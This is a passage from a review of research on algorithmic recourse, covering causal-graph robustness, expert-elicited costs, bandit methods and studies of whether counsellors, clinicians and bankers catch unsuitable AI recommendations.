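Applicants probably know more about some causal links than others. They can say what they usually do with extra money, but may have no idea how closing a credit card would affect their credit score. A debt counsellor who has seen many clients close cards would be a better person to ask. No experiment has yet compared applicants and debt counsellors as sources for this kind of causal model.

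### Hedging over several possible graphs

Another approach is to look for a plan that works whichever graph is right. Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* because several graphs can fit the same data equally well. Records showing that people with more savings have less debt, for example, could mean that savings help people pay off debt or that debt stops them saving.

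In their example of a mortgage applicant, the easiest plan under each of these explanations fails under the other. A slightly harder plan that changes both savings and debt works under both. The invented applicant could also hedge by aiming for a raise of $15,000 instead of $13,600, which would be enough even if they saved none of it.

The software lists the candidate graphs and fits a set of equations to each one. For each graph, it then estimates the score a person would get after a plan, and how uncertain that estimate is. A plan passes under a graph G if

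expected score − 2 × standard deviation of the score ≥ 0.5

where 0.5 is the pass mark. Worst-Case Recourse looks for the cheapest plan that passes under every graph. Graph-Weighted Recourse gives each graph a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and looks for the cheapest plan that passes under graphs with a combined weight of at least, say, 0.8.

Sometimes no plan can pass under every graph. For example, a lender might look only at savings, while an applicant can change only their income. If income affects savings, a big enough raise will get the loan approved. If savings affect income instead, perhaps because people with savings can afford to train for better jobs, no raise will help. If it's unclear from the data which is true, the worst-case method can't recommend a plan.

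Relaxing the requirement gives more people a plan, but the plan may not work. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 refused people, the worst-case method offered 341 plans, of which 251 succeeded. With equal weights and a required weight of 0.8, the graph-weighted method offered 436 plans, but only 184 succeeded. All 436 had passed a second check on new samples from the software's own models. That check couldn't reveal the problem, because the rule allowed a plan to fail under four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph could be one of those four.

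Another of their simulations suggests how much one piece of causal knowledge could help. They built a loan model in which income affects savings, and tested people who couldn't raise their savings directly. When all the candidate graphs correctly showed income affecting savings and disagreed only about two other arrows, the worst-case method offered 200 plans per 1,000 people, and 186 succeeded. When the researchers added graphs with the income–savings arrow reversed, it offered only 19 plans, and 17 succeeded. Someone who could have confirmed that income affects savings would have made about 170 more successful plans possible. However, the graph-weighted method also produced 186 successful plans, out of 202, when plans had to pass under only half of the larger set of graphs. The larger set was a stress test, since enough data could in principle have ruled out the reversed arrow.

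Experts could also supply the weights. Li and colleagues tested the effects of right and wrong weights in a simulation of 500 people, with a required weight of 0.8.

| Weights on the 20 graphs | Plans offered | Plans that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 205 | 162 |
| 80% on the true graph | 236 | 236 |
| 80% on a misleading graph | 258 | 38 |

The researchers picked the misleading graph because it exaggerated the effects of easy actions, so most mistaken experts would probably do less damage. But the mistake is realistic, because an expert who overestimates what small changes can achieve would favour such a graph. The software would then find plans for more people, which the lender might take as a sign that the expert had helped.

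Li and colleagues recommend listing the graphs under which a plan fails. An adviser could use this list to decide what to ask. For example, if a plan fails only when savings affect income, the adviser needs to ask only about that link.

### Collecting experts' judgements in advance

People who can't draw a causal graph may still recognise an impossible plan. In *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) give the example of a plan to get a master's degree without getting any older. The resulting profile can be plausible, because other people of the same age have the degree, but this person can't reach it because studying takes time. They call a plan globally feasible if it obeys causal rules that apply to everyone, and locally feasible if it also suits one person's circumstances, such as having a family that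 can't move to another city.

The researchers describe a way to learn these rules from yes-or-no labels. A neural network generates counterfactuals, and someone marks each one as feasible or not, without having to explain why. The researchers then retrain the network to produce counterfactuals closer to the feasible examples and further from the infeasible ones.

One test on the Adult census data used the rule that age can't fall. To make the rule harder to learn, the researchers selected data in which high earners tended to be younger, so becoming younger looked like a good way to earn more. After 100 labels, nearly 80% of the network's counterfactuals obeyed the rule. However, a short program supplied the labels, not a person. A designer could also have written the rule directly into the software, as Ustun and colleagues did, and every plan would have obeyed it. Labels make more sense for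 rules that people can't easily put into words, and this test doesn't show how many labels those rules would need. One hundred is far more than most applicants would provide for their own plan, so labelling seems better suited to experts setting up a system for many people.

Experts can also judge how hard changes are. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, propose asking experts which of two features is harder to change. The researchers use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the answers into costs:

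share of comparisons in which feature i is harder than feature j = exp(βᵢ) ÷ (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

β is the cost of changing a feature. If 80% of experts say that income is harder to change than savings, income's cost is higher by ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or about 1.4. If they split evenly, the costs are equal.

This formula treats agreement between experts as a measure of difficulty. If 99% of experts think income is slightly harder to change than savings, the gap is about 4.6. If only 60% think income is harder, but they believe it is ten times as hard, the gap is about 0.4. The formula may therefore rank features sensibly but still give the wrong answer when the software compares a small change in one feature with a large change in another.

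Rawal and Lakkaraju generated the comparisons in their experiments at random. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) suggests getting comparisons from financial advisers, but its expert advice was also "purely synthetic". Neither work shows whether real advisers would agree with each other or with the people they advise.

Average effort scores can mislead even when they are perfectly accurate. Suppose half of a lender's applicants find the debt plan easy, with an effort score of 1, and the income plan hard, with a score of 5. The other half find the reverse, and everyone gives the savings plan 2.5. The debt and income plans each average 3, so the software recommends the savings plan to everyone, although it takes each applicant two and a half times as much effort as their easiest plan. Real people can disagree this much, as GAM Coach's users did about changing the loan amount.

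Personal costs, like those Choudhury and colleagues fitted to each participant's choices, avoid this problem. Expert costs could still be the starting point for a system like PEAR.

Average costs are more suitable when a reviewer wants to compare groups, which is the purpose of Rawal and Lakkaraju's system, AReS. It summarises the plans for a whole population as a short set of if-then rules, so that a reviewer can see whether, for example, one racial group has to change more features than another. The researchers built a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features, then showed 21 participants either the AReS summary or averages of individual plans. Of those who saw the summary, 90% noticed the bias, compared with 20% of the others. In a later test with a logistic regression model, 88.9% of each group noticed it, so the summary doesn't always help. The participants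 were real people, but the researchers had planted the bias and asked them whether there was one.

### Letting an expert compete with the algorithm

A system can ask for expert knowledge one case at a time instead of collecting it in advance. *HR-Bandit* (Cao, Gao and Keyvanshokooh, 2024) presents a method for doctors who have to choose a treatment and also recommend changes that would make it more effective, such as lowering blood sugar. The algorithm learns from each patient's result rather than explaining a finished model, so it may give the first patients poor advice. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, because the algorithm has to try options to find out which ones work.

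For each patient, HR-Bandit does the following:

1. It chooses the treatment and the changes that look best on an optimistic estimate, and calculates a range for how much they would help. The changes have to stay within a set distance of the patient's current condition.
2. If the range is wider than a set limit, it asks an expert for a proposal.
3. It uses the expert's proposal if the most optimistic estimate for it is higher than the most pessimistic estimate for its own. The expert's proposal must also be uncertain enough for the algorithm to learn something by trying it.
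4. It observes the result and updates its estimates.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that its own proposal will produce a benefit of between 3 and 7. That range is wider than the limit of 1, so it consults a doctor, whose proposal it estimates will produce between 2.5 and 5.5. Since 5.5 is higher than 3, the doctor's proposal could be better, and the algorithm uses it even though its own has the higher midpoint. Hundreds of patients later, it might estimate a benefit of between 4.6 and 5.4 for its own proposal, a range narrow enough for it to act without consulting the doctor.

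Cao and colleagues measure performance by regret, here how much less patients benefit than they would have from the best possible choices. They prove three guarantees.

| Guarantee | What it means | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Better early performance | While the algorithm knows little, the regret for each patient is at most twice the expert's largest shortfall from the best choice | The expert is always close to the best choice, and the designers know how close; the algorithm's uncertainty doesn't differ too much between options |
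| Protection against a bad expert | Over many patients, total regret grows no faster than it would without an expert | The expert can be as bad as you like, but the benefits must follow the algorithm's linear formula |
| Limited requests for help | The algorithm eventually stops needing the expert | It keeps collecting informative data about every treatment |

The protection applies to the long run. With or without an expert, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of patients, so a hundred times as many patients means about ten times as much regret. But regret can grow at the same rate in both cases and still be much larger in one. A bad expert could still harm some early patients, who gain nothing from how well the algorithm does later.

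Cao and colleagues tested the method on invented patients and two health datasets. One dataset contains records of 100 volunteers who gave semen samples for a fertility study. The algorithm had to decide whether to recommend surgery and how much each person should change their drinking, smoking and time spent sitting. The researchers simulated the patients' results and the expert, who made the best choice 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. HR-Bandit had lower regret than the same algorithm without an expert, and needed only a limited number of requests to the expert. On the invented patients, the researchers also tried an expert who was right only 30% of the time, and the average regret per patient still fell over time.

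The health advice is not reliable enough to follow. To simulate results, the researchers fitted one linear formula to the volunteers who had had surgery and another to those who hadn't, then treated both as true. In the first, alcohol mattered most, so the algorithm recommended that surgery patients focus on drinking less alcohol and sitting less. In the second, smoking mattered most. With so few volunteers, and no experiment to separate cause from correlation, these differences could easily be artifacts of the data. The method also assumes that patients do exactly what it recommends, which Cao and colleagues list as a limitation.

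A bigger problem for recourse is that the simulated expert had no information about the patients beyond their records. HR-Bandit uses the expert to speed up learning that could eventually be done from data alone. But data about other patients can't show that a particular patient looks after a parent and can't exercise in the evenings. As records accumulate, the algorithm becomes more certain and stops consulting the expert, even though it still lacks this information. A system that gives people plans would need another reason to consult someone, such as a plan taking up a lot of a person's time, even when the algorithm is confident.

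### When a person makes the final decision

So far, we have counted a plan as successful if the model approves the applicant. At some lenders, the model only produces a score and a person makes the final decision. Suppose the invented applicant borrows $30,000 from a brother for a week, puts it in a savings account and applies again. The model now gives a score of 6. A loan officer who sees the deposit will probably ask where it came from and refuse the loan.

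Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, compare such plans to adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. In their setting, a bank's experts see the model's score but can overrule it. With f for the model's decision and y for the experts', a plan that takes an applicant from x to x′ is non-adversarial if:

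- x′ is close to x
- f(x′) ≠ f(x), so the model changes its decision
- f(x′) = y(x′), so the experts agree with the new decision

Most recourse methods check only the first two conditions. If the easiest way to change the model's decision relies on a mistake in the model, a search for the easiest change will find that mistake. The experts have no reason to make the same mistake.

Leemann and colleagues looked for ways to make plans more convincing, using data on law school admissions, two kinds of credit and criminal reoffending. A program stood in for a panel of experts by finding the five most similar people in a separate part of the data, using only some of the features, and taking a majority vote. If the panel rejected a plan, the simulated applicant went 10% further in the same direction and tried again, up to five times. After five retries, a plan to pay off $10,000 of debt would have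 grown to about $16,100. For a real applicant, each retry could mean several more months of work and another refusal.

The researchers compared three recourse methods with three that security researchers use to attack models. The attack methods were often better at convincing the panel than a standard recourse method based on the work of Wachter and colleagues. Recourse methods try to stop as soon as the model's decision changes to approval, while attack methods tend to go further. The larger changes require more effort from the applicant but make the panel more likely to agree.

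Improving the model helped more than changing the cost function, which made little difference. When Leemann and colleagues reversed a quarter of the decisions in the training data, the model's accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but applicants tended to need more retries. Training the model to resist attacks helped, especially on the admissions data. The lender has to make these improvements, because applicants and advisers can't correct the model.

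The simulated panel had no information beyond the data, so it could not ask about a sudden deposit. It also always voted independently, whereas real loan officers might simply follow the score and so approve a plan that exploits the model's mistakes.

A lender whose experts use their own judgement could ask them to review a plan before sending it out. Leemann and colleagues point out that experts would struggle to state exact thresholds, because the features interact, but can give a decision on a particular example. A reviewer could therefore decide whether they would approve the profile the applicant would have after completing the plan. Reviewing every plan would take a lot of time, so the lender might check only the plans that require the most work, or one typical plan for each group of similar applicants.

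## Do advisers notice when a recommended plan does not fit the person?

An adviser who has information the software lacks can fix a plan, but only if they compare the plan with what they know. Most of the experiments described so far used programs in place of experts, so they don't measure how often people make that comparison. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) tested this with people in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*. They gave participants one important fact that the software lacked and recorded whether it changed the plans they chose.

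### Choosing courses against a deadline

Participants in the three online experiments acted as career counsellors for college students whose internship applications had been rejected. For each student, they saw a short résumé with zero to five stars in each of four skills, a timetable of courses for the next three semesters, and feedback from a "hiring manager", which was really an explanation of a model's decision. They could choose up to four courses, each of which would add one star to a skill before the student applied again. Neither the model nor the software that produced the explanations used the timetable. This is a small version of the problem Barocas and colleagues described, in which a plan ignores circumstances outside the data.

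The counsellors had to get each student accepted, and do it quickly. The instructions explained that the students were struggling to pay their rent and would have to drop out if they were evicted. An accepted plan earned the participant a bonus of 5 cents if it took two semesters and 1 cent if it took three. A rejected plan earned nothing. (The researchers also offered 10 cents for a one-semester plan, but no such plan could succeed.)

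The first experiment compared two kinds of feedback. A counterfactual showed the closest résumé that the model would have accepted. Reason codes listed the three most important skills in order, but not how many stars the student needed. In half the tasks, the student could complete the counterfactual's courses in two semesters. In the other half, the timetable made those courses take three semesters, even though a different set would have worked in two.

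The model's weights show why the two formats might lead to different plans. A star in the most important skill was worth 0.8 points, and stars in the others were worth 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose a student is 2.4 points short. Three courses in the top skill would be exactly enough, but the timetable offers only two of them before the third semester. Two courses in the top skill and two in the second would add 2.6 points, so the student could apply a semester earlier. A counsellor with reason codes knows which skill is the best substitute, while one with the counterfactual knows only that three more stars in one skill would work. The second counsellor would have to guess and could choose a combination that falls short, such as one course in the top skill and three in the second, which would add only 2.3 points.

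### What the counsellors did

Upadhyay and colleagues analysed the answers of 100 people who passed two attention checks. The model accepted 78.5% of plans made with counterfactuals and 77.2% of those made with reason codes, a difference that was not statistically significant. They had expected counterfactuals to lead to more acceptances, since each one contained a plan that was certain to work.

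When the timetable fitted the advice, accepted plans took an average of 2.00 semesters with counterfactuals and 2.08 with reason codes. When the timetable conflicted with the advice, the averages were 2.90 and 2.47. Every accepted plan took either two or three semesters, so in the conflicting case about one in ten accepted plans took two semesters with counterfactuals, compared with about half with reason codes.

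After their last task, participants explained how they had chosen the courses. Most of those with a counterfactual had followed it closely. The few who didn't usually wanted to save time, for instance by adding courses in skills where the student was already strong. People with reason codes mentioned time more often, and many of them skipped the late courses in the top skill and took more in the second. One wrote, "Time here was more important than the elective."

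The averages leave out some of the people who noticed the conflict, because the researchers measured duration only for accepted plans. If a counsellor saw the problem and tried a faster plan that was rejected, that attempt doesn't count towards the 2.90 average. The comparison under conflict also excluded 18 of the 100 participants because they had no accepted plans with at least one of the formats. Still, if the acceptance rate under conflict was close to the overall 78.5%, about 71% of the counterfactual tasks ended in an accepted three-semester plan, so at most 29% could have been attempts at something faster.

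### Was it prudent to follow the advice?

Participants could argue that they were right to follow the counterfactual, because it was sure to succeed and a faster plan might not. Following it under conflict earned 1 cent. A two-semester plan with probability p of being accepted would earn 5p cents on average, so departing from the advice earned more on average whenever p was above one in five.

With reason codes, participants easily passed that mark. The model accepted about 77% of their plans under conflict, and about 53% of those took two semesters, so roughly 41% of these tasks ended in a fast acceptance. Their average bonus works out to about 2.4 cents per task, compared with about 1.1 cents with counterfactuals.

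However, people who saw a counterfactual had less information for designing an alternative. If we again use the overall acceptance rate of 78.5%, about 8% of their tasks under conflict ended in a fast acceptance and 21.5% in rejection. If every rejection was a failed attempt at a faster plan, such attempts succeeded about 27% of the time, slightly more than one in five. But Upadhyay and colleagues don't give a separate acceptance rate for counterfactuals under conflict. If it was 70%, the estimate falls to 19%, just under one in five, and following the advice was marginally the better choice.

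The bonus calculation is therefore only a weak reason to blame the people who followed the counterfactual. It is a stronger argument against the counterfactual format, because each participant used both kinds of feedback and they did much better with reason codes.

The calculation changes if the counsellor puts the student first. A student who would lose their home before the third semester gains little from a three-semester plan, so a faster plan would be worth trying even at odds below one in five. Participants also had reason to suspect that faster plans existed, because both practice tasks had conflicting timetables and the software prompted people to try again if their plan took three semesters.

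But participants had little money at stake. Each saw only three conflicting timetables with a counterfactual, so finding the fast plan every time would have earned them 15 cents instead of 3, on top of a base payment of $4. Some may have decided that it wasn't worth the effort. A real counsellor would have more reason to look for a better plan, but also more to lose if that plan failed.

Upadhyay and colleagues interpret the result as over-reliance, which is a fair description because people followed advice that didn't suit the student. They may have done so because they missed the conflict, saw it but couldn't think of a safe alternative, or didn't want to spend time on it. An adviser who misses a conflict needs a reminder to check the timetable, while one who can't find an alternative needs more information about the model.

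### More detail, or a second plan

The next two experiments tested possible improvements on reason codes. Experiment 2 used feature attributions, displayed as bars showing how much each skill counted relative to the others. Experiment 3 showed two counterfactuals side by side and added a third kind of timetable, in which the student could complete only one of the two plans in two semesters.

| Experiment | Feedback | Plans accepted | Semesters, no conflict | Semesters, conflict | Preferred by |
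|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 | 74% |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 | 26% |
| 2 | Feature attributions | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 | 76% |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 | 24% |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 | 75% |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 | 25% |

The bars didn't help. Acceptance was about the same as with reason codes, and plans were slightly but significantly slower under conflict. Participants' comments suggest why. One took two astronomy courses because that skill had "almost double the importance of the others", and under conflict the top skill was the one with the late courses. The difference was clearest among people who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, perhaps because they paid more attention to the lengths of the bars. This finding comes from splitting one experiment's participants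 into two groups, so it could be chance.

A second counterfactual did help people get accepted, and its advantage over reason codes held for all three kinds of timetable, perhaps because people who disliked one plan could switch to another that was also certain to work. When only one of the two plans fitted into two semesters, most people chose it, and accepted plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with reason codes. So participants could use the timetable, at least to choose between finished plans.

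When neither plan fitted, people nearly always took three semesters. Some wrote that they felt they had no choice. One blamed the lack of a calculus course in the autumn, which means they had seen the conflict and followed the advice anyway. Budde and colleagues similarly object that methods offering people several counterfactuals to choose from don't ensure that any of them is feasible for that person. Their own questionnaires would not have solved this problem, because they include no question about how soon a person could make a change.

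### Why people preferred the less useful format

In each experiment, about three-quarters of participants preferred the alternative over reason codes. Those who chose counterfactuals liked having exact numbers and clear expectations, which made it easier to pick courses. Those who preferred reason codes said the codes left more room for choice, and one said the format "feels more like advice".

The way the researchers asked the question may have contributed to this gap between what people liked and what helped them. Participants saw a rejected résumé and both kinds of feedback, but no timetable, so nothing on the screen reminded them that feedback could conflict with a timetable. They had just learned how many of their plans had succeeded and their total bonus, but not how they had done with each format, so anyone who had lost bonuses by following counterfactuals couldn't have known it.

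The preference for counterfactuals would also be reasonable if conflicts were rare. In Experiment 1, counterfactuals saved 0.08 semesters when the timetable fitted and cost 0.43 when it conflicted. If conflicts occur in a share q of cases, reason codes are faster on average when

0.43 × q > 0.08 × (1 − q)

which is true when q is above about 16%. Upadhyay and colleagues argue that conflicts are the more realistic case, because no dataset covers everything that matters to a person. When Tominaga and colleagues gave people plans for a car loan, about 4% contained a change that was impossible for that person. But that figure doesn't count changes that were possible but slow, expensive or disruptive, so the true rate of conflict could be well above 16%.

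### Would reason codes work as well elsewhere?

The experiments used invented résumés and participants from an online recruitment site, who were neither trained counsellors nor rejected applicants. A student at risk of eviction might well check the timetable first. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge these limits but argue that one clear failure is enough to show that counterfactuals can mislead people. They also expect real decisions to involve more hidden circumstances than their task did. They make a good case that the problem exists, but the experiments don't measure how often a university's own advisers would make the same mistake.

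There is more reason to doubt that reason codes would do as well elsewhere. The model added up points for four skills, so a ranked list of the top three gave the full order. A lender's model might have dozens of features, and a list of the top few would give much less information about which substitutes could work.

In the internship task, extra stars in one skill could make up for missing stars in another, but such substitution doesn't work when several rules each block a request, as in the public-housing example. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V studied, when a refusal had more than one independent reason, fixing only one almost never reversed it. In the food-assistance rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of circumstances that led to refusal had at least two reasons, although real applicants won't be spread evenly across the combinations. If a counsellor skipped the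 hardest requirement and worked on the next one, as many participants sensibly did with the courses, these rules would still refuse the request.

### People who know what the algorithm doesn't

Another set of online experiments, reported in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, suggests why people might follow an algorithm too closely when they know better. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's forecasts, and sometimes had useful information that the algorithm lacked. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had this information.

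Suppose a shop manager always averages their own sales forecast with an algorithm's, and the algorithm predicts 100 sales. The manager knows there will be a festival next door and correctly expects 200, but settles on 150. In an ordinary week, the manager has only a hunch that sales will be 120 and settles on 110, when they should have kept the algorithm's forecast of 100. In the experiment, this habit increased prediction errors by 20% to 61%.

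Telling people which features the algorithm used reduced the error by 25%, even when they couldn't see how the algorithm worked. Encouraging people to depart from the forecast only because of their private information reduced it by 34%. A recourse system could similarly display a notice beside each plan that the software hadn't considered course dates. Upadhyay and colleagues didn't test such a notice. It might help less with plans than with forecasts, because a forecaster who knows about the festival can raise the number, while a counsellor who knows about the timetable still has to find another set of courses that the model would accept.

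Records of real advisers at work are more encouraging. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) studied five advisers at Georgia State University who held 5,269 meetings with students over four years. As part of a randomised trial of more intensive advising, the advisers received algorithmic alerts about students at risk. Students in the programme earned better grades and were more likely to graduate than those with ordinary advisers, but Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions to show a significant improvement.

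Schechtman and colleagues tested whether the advisers used information that wasn't in the students' records. They paired students with nearly identical records and randomly swapped the advisers' actions between them. If the advisers had responded only to the records, and their actions had made no difference, the swapped actions should have predicted the students' results about as well as the real ones. For five of the 20 types of action, the real ones predicted results better. These five types made up two-thirds of the advisers' actions, which the researchers conclude were plausibly based on knowledge the algorithm lacked.

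That figure is generous, because it counts every use of a type of action that passed the test, and all five types only narrowly reached statistical significance. There are also other explanations. Students who ask for help with next term's schedule are probably planning to stay, whatever the adviser does. Three of the five types were associated with worse results, perhaps because advisers had spotted students in trouble, or because the advice was bad. The researchers prove that records, actions and results alone can't settle the question, so they also read the advisers' notes. These often mentioned money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. One adviser put together a schedule with classrooms close to each other for a student whose medical condition made it hard to walk far.

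That adviser fitted the courses to a fact outside the data, which most of the online counsellors failed to do. But the algorithm at Georgia State flagged students without recommending a plan, so advisers could begin with the student's situation. The online counsellors were given a finished plan and had to work out what was wrong with it. The two groups also differed in training, pay and time with each student, so the comparison can't show how much the finished plan contributed to the online counsellors' failures.

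## Do professional reviewers catch faulty AI recommendations?

Researchers have rarely tested whether professionals can spot a faulty recourse plan. The participants who followed counterfactuals into a third semester of courses weren't trained counsellors, and the Georgia State advisers received alerts rather than plans. The closest evidence comes from studies of clinicians, bankers and recruiters who judged other kinds of AI output, such as altered medical records and hiring recommendations. None checked a plan that a refused applicant would have to carry out, so the results apply only partly to a lender's reviewers.

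### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a lender's software produces 100 plans, of which 20 are faulty. A reviewer can err by releasing a faulty plan or stopping a sound one. Their hit rate is the share of faulty plans they stop, and their false-alarm rate is the share of sound plans they stop. The table compares three invented reviewers.

| Reviewer | Faulty plans stopped | Sound plans stopped | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Agreement with the software | Correct decisions |
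|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks carefully | 16 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 80% | 10% | 76% | 88% |
| Guesses | 5 of 20 | 19 of 80 | 25% | 24% | 76% | 66% |
| Approves everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

The careful reviewer and the guesser each agree with the software on about 76 plans, but the careful reviewer catches more than three times as many faults. A lender that records only how often reviewers overrule the software couldn't tell the two apart. The share of correct decisions can also mislead, since someone who approves every plan without reading it is still right 80% of the time.

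*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which tested people using AI to help them write, defines over-reliance as missing an error in the AI's plan or draft, and under-reliance as doubting a plan or draft that has no errors. The over-reliance rate is therefore 100% minus the hit rate, and the under-reliance rate is the false-alarm rate. Participants tended to judge the AI's work correctly more often when it contained errors than when it didn't, so a test that used only faulty work would have overstated their accuracy.

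To measure how often reviewers catch faulty recommendations, someone has to know which ones are faulty. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately making a system's advice worse and checking whether people still follow it. A lender could do this by adding plans with known faults to a reviewer's normal work. It would also have to include sound plans, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

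### Clinicians and counterfactuals

*Improving Rare Medication Recommendation with Counterfactual Data Augmentation and Large Language Models* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite intensive-care records as if patients had received a drug they were never given. The model changed the diagnoses, procedures and other drugs to match. The altered records were meant as extra training data for a system that recommends rarely prescribed drugs, so they needed to look realistic. A licensed expert tried to tell 50 original records from 50 altered ones and got 45% right. Language models got 50% to 61% right.

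Kang and colleagues took the result as a sign that the altered records were plausible. The 45% accuracy covers both sets of records, so it isn't the share of altered records that the expert caught. Because the two sets were the same size, it means that the expert labelled five more original records than altered ones as altered. With only 100 records, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so the expert may have been guessing.

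The expert also had to decide whether a record was genuine, not whether the treatment was right for the patient. The two judgments can differ, because an altered record can describe good treatment and a genuine one can contain a doctor's mistake. The study still suggests that reviewers can learn little from how realistic a recommendation looks, since a plausible plan can be impossible for a particular applicant.

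In Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues' *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025), three practitioners with between three and more than 40 years' experience of reading heart traces looked at counterfactual traces. Software had made these by altering parts of a patient's trace so that a model would give a different diagnosis. The practitioners were concerned when the changes didn't fit what they knew about the heart. For example, when the software turned a normal trace into one showing a heart attack, it changed signals from parts of the chest that didn't match where such damage usually appears. They also said some unexpected changes drew their attention to subtle features they might have overlooked.

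But the practitioners couldn't tell by looking whether an altered trace would change the model's diagnosis. The researchers tested this by computer. In the version of the software that aligned the heartbeats, 81% of the altered traces produced the intended diagnosis, but only 13% did when that diagnosis was a thickened heart muscle. The practitioners and the computer test could therefore find different faults. Mozolewski and colleagues didn't plant errors or count how many the practitioners found, so their interviews can't show what share of errors practitioners catch.

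An earlier experiment did count them. In *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, Lee and Chew (2023) recruited seven therapists, averaging about 13 years' experience, and ten students with no experience of stroke rehabilitation. Participants watched videos of stroke patients raising a hand to the mouth as if drinking, and scored the quality of the movement. They then saw an AI's score and could change their own. In one condition, the AI listed the three measurements that had mattered most to its score. In the other, it also gave counterfactuals, which described how the measurements would have to change for it to give a different score. In each condition, the AI scored three videos correctly and five incorrectly.

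Lee and Chew report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong outputs by 21%. That figure is the net increase in correct decisions of every kind, 29 out of 136. Their more detailed counts allow the changes in hits and false alarms to be calculated separately.

| Change when the AI added counterfactuals | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| More wrong outputs rejected | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 |
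| Rise in hit rate | 31 points | 56 points |
| More right outputs rejected | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 |
| Rise in false-alarm rate | 29 points | 13 points |

The students became better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. The therapists' rejection rates for wrong and right outputs rose by almost the same amount, which suggests that they mostly became more sceptical of all the AI's outputs. This scepticism helped because the AI was wrong about most of the videos. If it had been wrong in only one case in ten and the therapists had reacted the same way, they would have rejected 31 more wrong outputs and 257 more right ones per 1,000 cases. This only illustrates the risk, because they would probably have trusted a more accurate AI more.

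Participants' trust ratings fell from 74 to 45 out of 100 when the system gave counterfactuals, which brought them closer to the AI's actual success rate of 37.5%. Each decision also took 18 seconds longer. The experiment is weak evidence about recourse because it included so few therapists and its counterfactuals explained a diagnosis instead of proposing a plan.

Later research gives little reason to expect explanations alone to solve the problem. A literature review summarised by Rosenbacke (2025) found that clinicians trusted AI more when it explained its advice, but that explanations could also lead to over-reliance. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with an alternative, such as the one a person was likely to pick. People followed wrong advice about as often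 with these explanations as with ordinary ones.

Explanations seem to help when they make the AI's mistake easy to see. In the experiments reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), people over-relied on the AI less when the explanation made its mistake more obvious. A counterfactual that lists target values can make a fault in those values obvious, such as a lower age, but not a fault that depends on something missing from the record, like a course timetable or a sick parent.

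### Bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment on lending and hiring, described in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up as many sets of numbers as they could in five minutes. They also played a game in which they received a loan that tripled in value, then decided how much to pay back.

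The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI to predict which applicants would do well. The "fair" AI considered age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" AI also considered gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each made 12 choices between two applicants. They earned more if the applicants they chose did more sums or repaid more of the loan. About a third had no AI, a third had recommendations from the fair AI, and a third had them from the generic AI. The researchers warned the group using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

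Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly higher grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Most would have earned significantly more by always following their AI, whether it was the fair or the generic one, but on average they earned no more with its help than without it.

The professionals agreed with only 55% of the generic AI's recommendations, but they still took on some of its bias against women. Without AI, their choices favoured women and Germans. With the generic AI, their choices favoured men and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the bias on nationality remained. The professionals' own stated preferences also affected their choices, by about the same amount with AI as without it.

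Thirteen of the professionals later took part in interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They thought they were better than an AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, and doubted that it could rate an interview. They also wanted to know whether their decisions had turned out well and when they should override a recommendation.

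The experiment gave the professionals no chance to show that they could judge an applicant's situation better than the AI. They saw only six characteristics of each applicant, and the generic AI used all six. A real loan officer could phone an applicant and ask about a recent illness. The results are strong evidence that professionals don't reliably filter out a biased pattern in recommendations, but little evidence about whether a reviewer with extra information would notice that a plan didn't suit someone.

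### When people improve on the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together on other kinds of task. The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023. Differences were measured in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring systems could be compared. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

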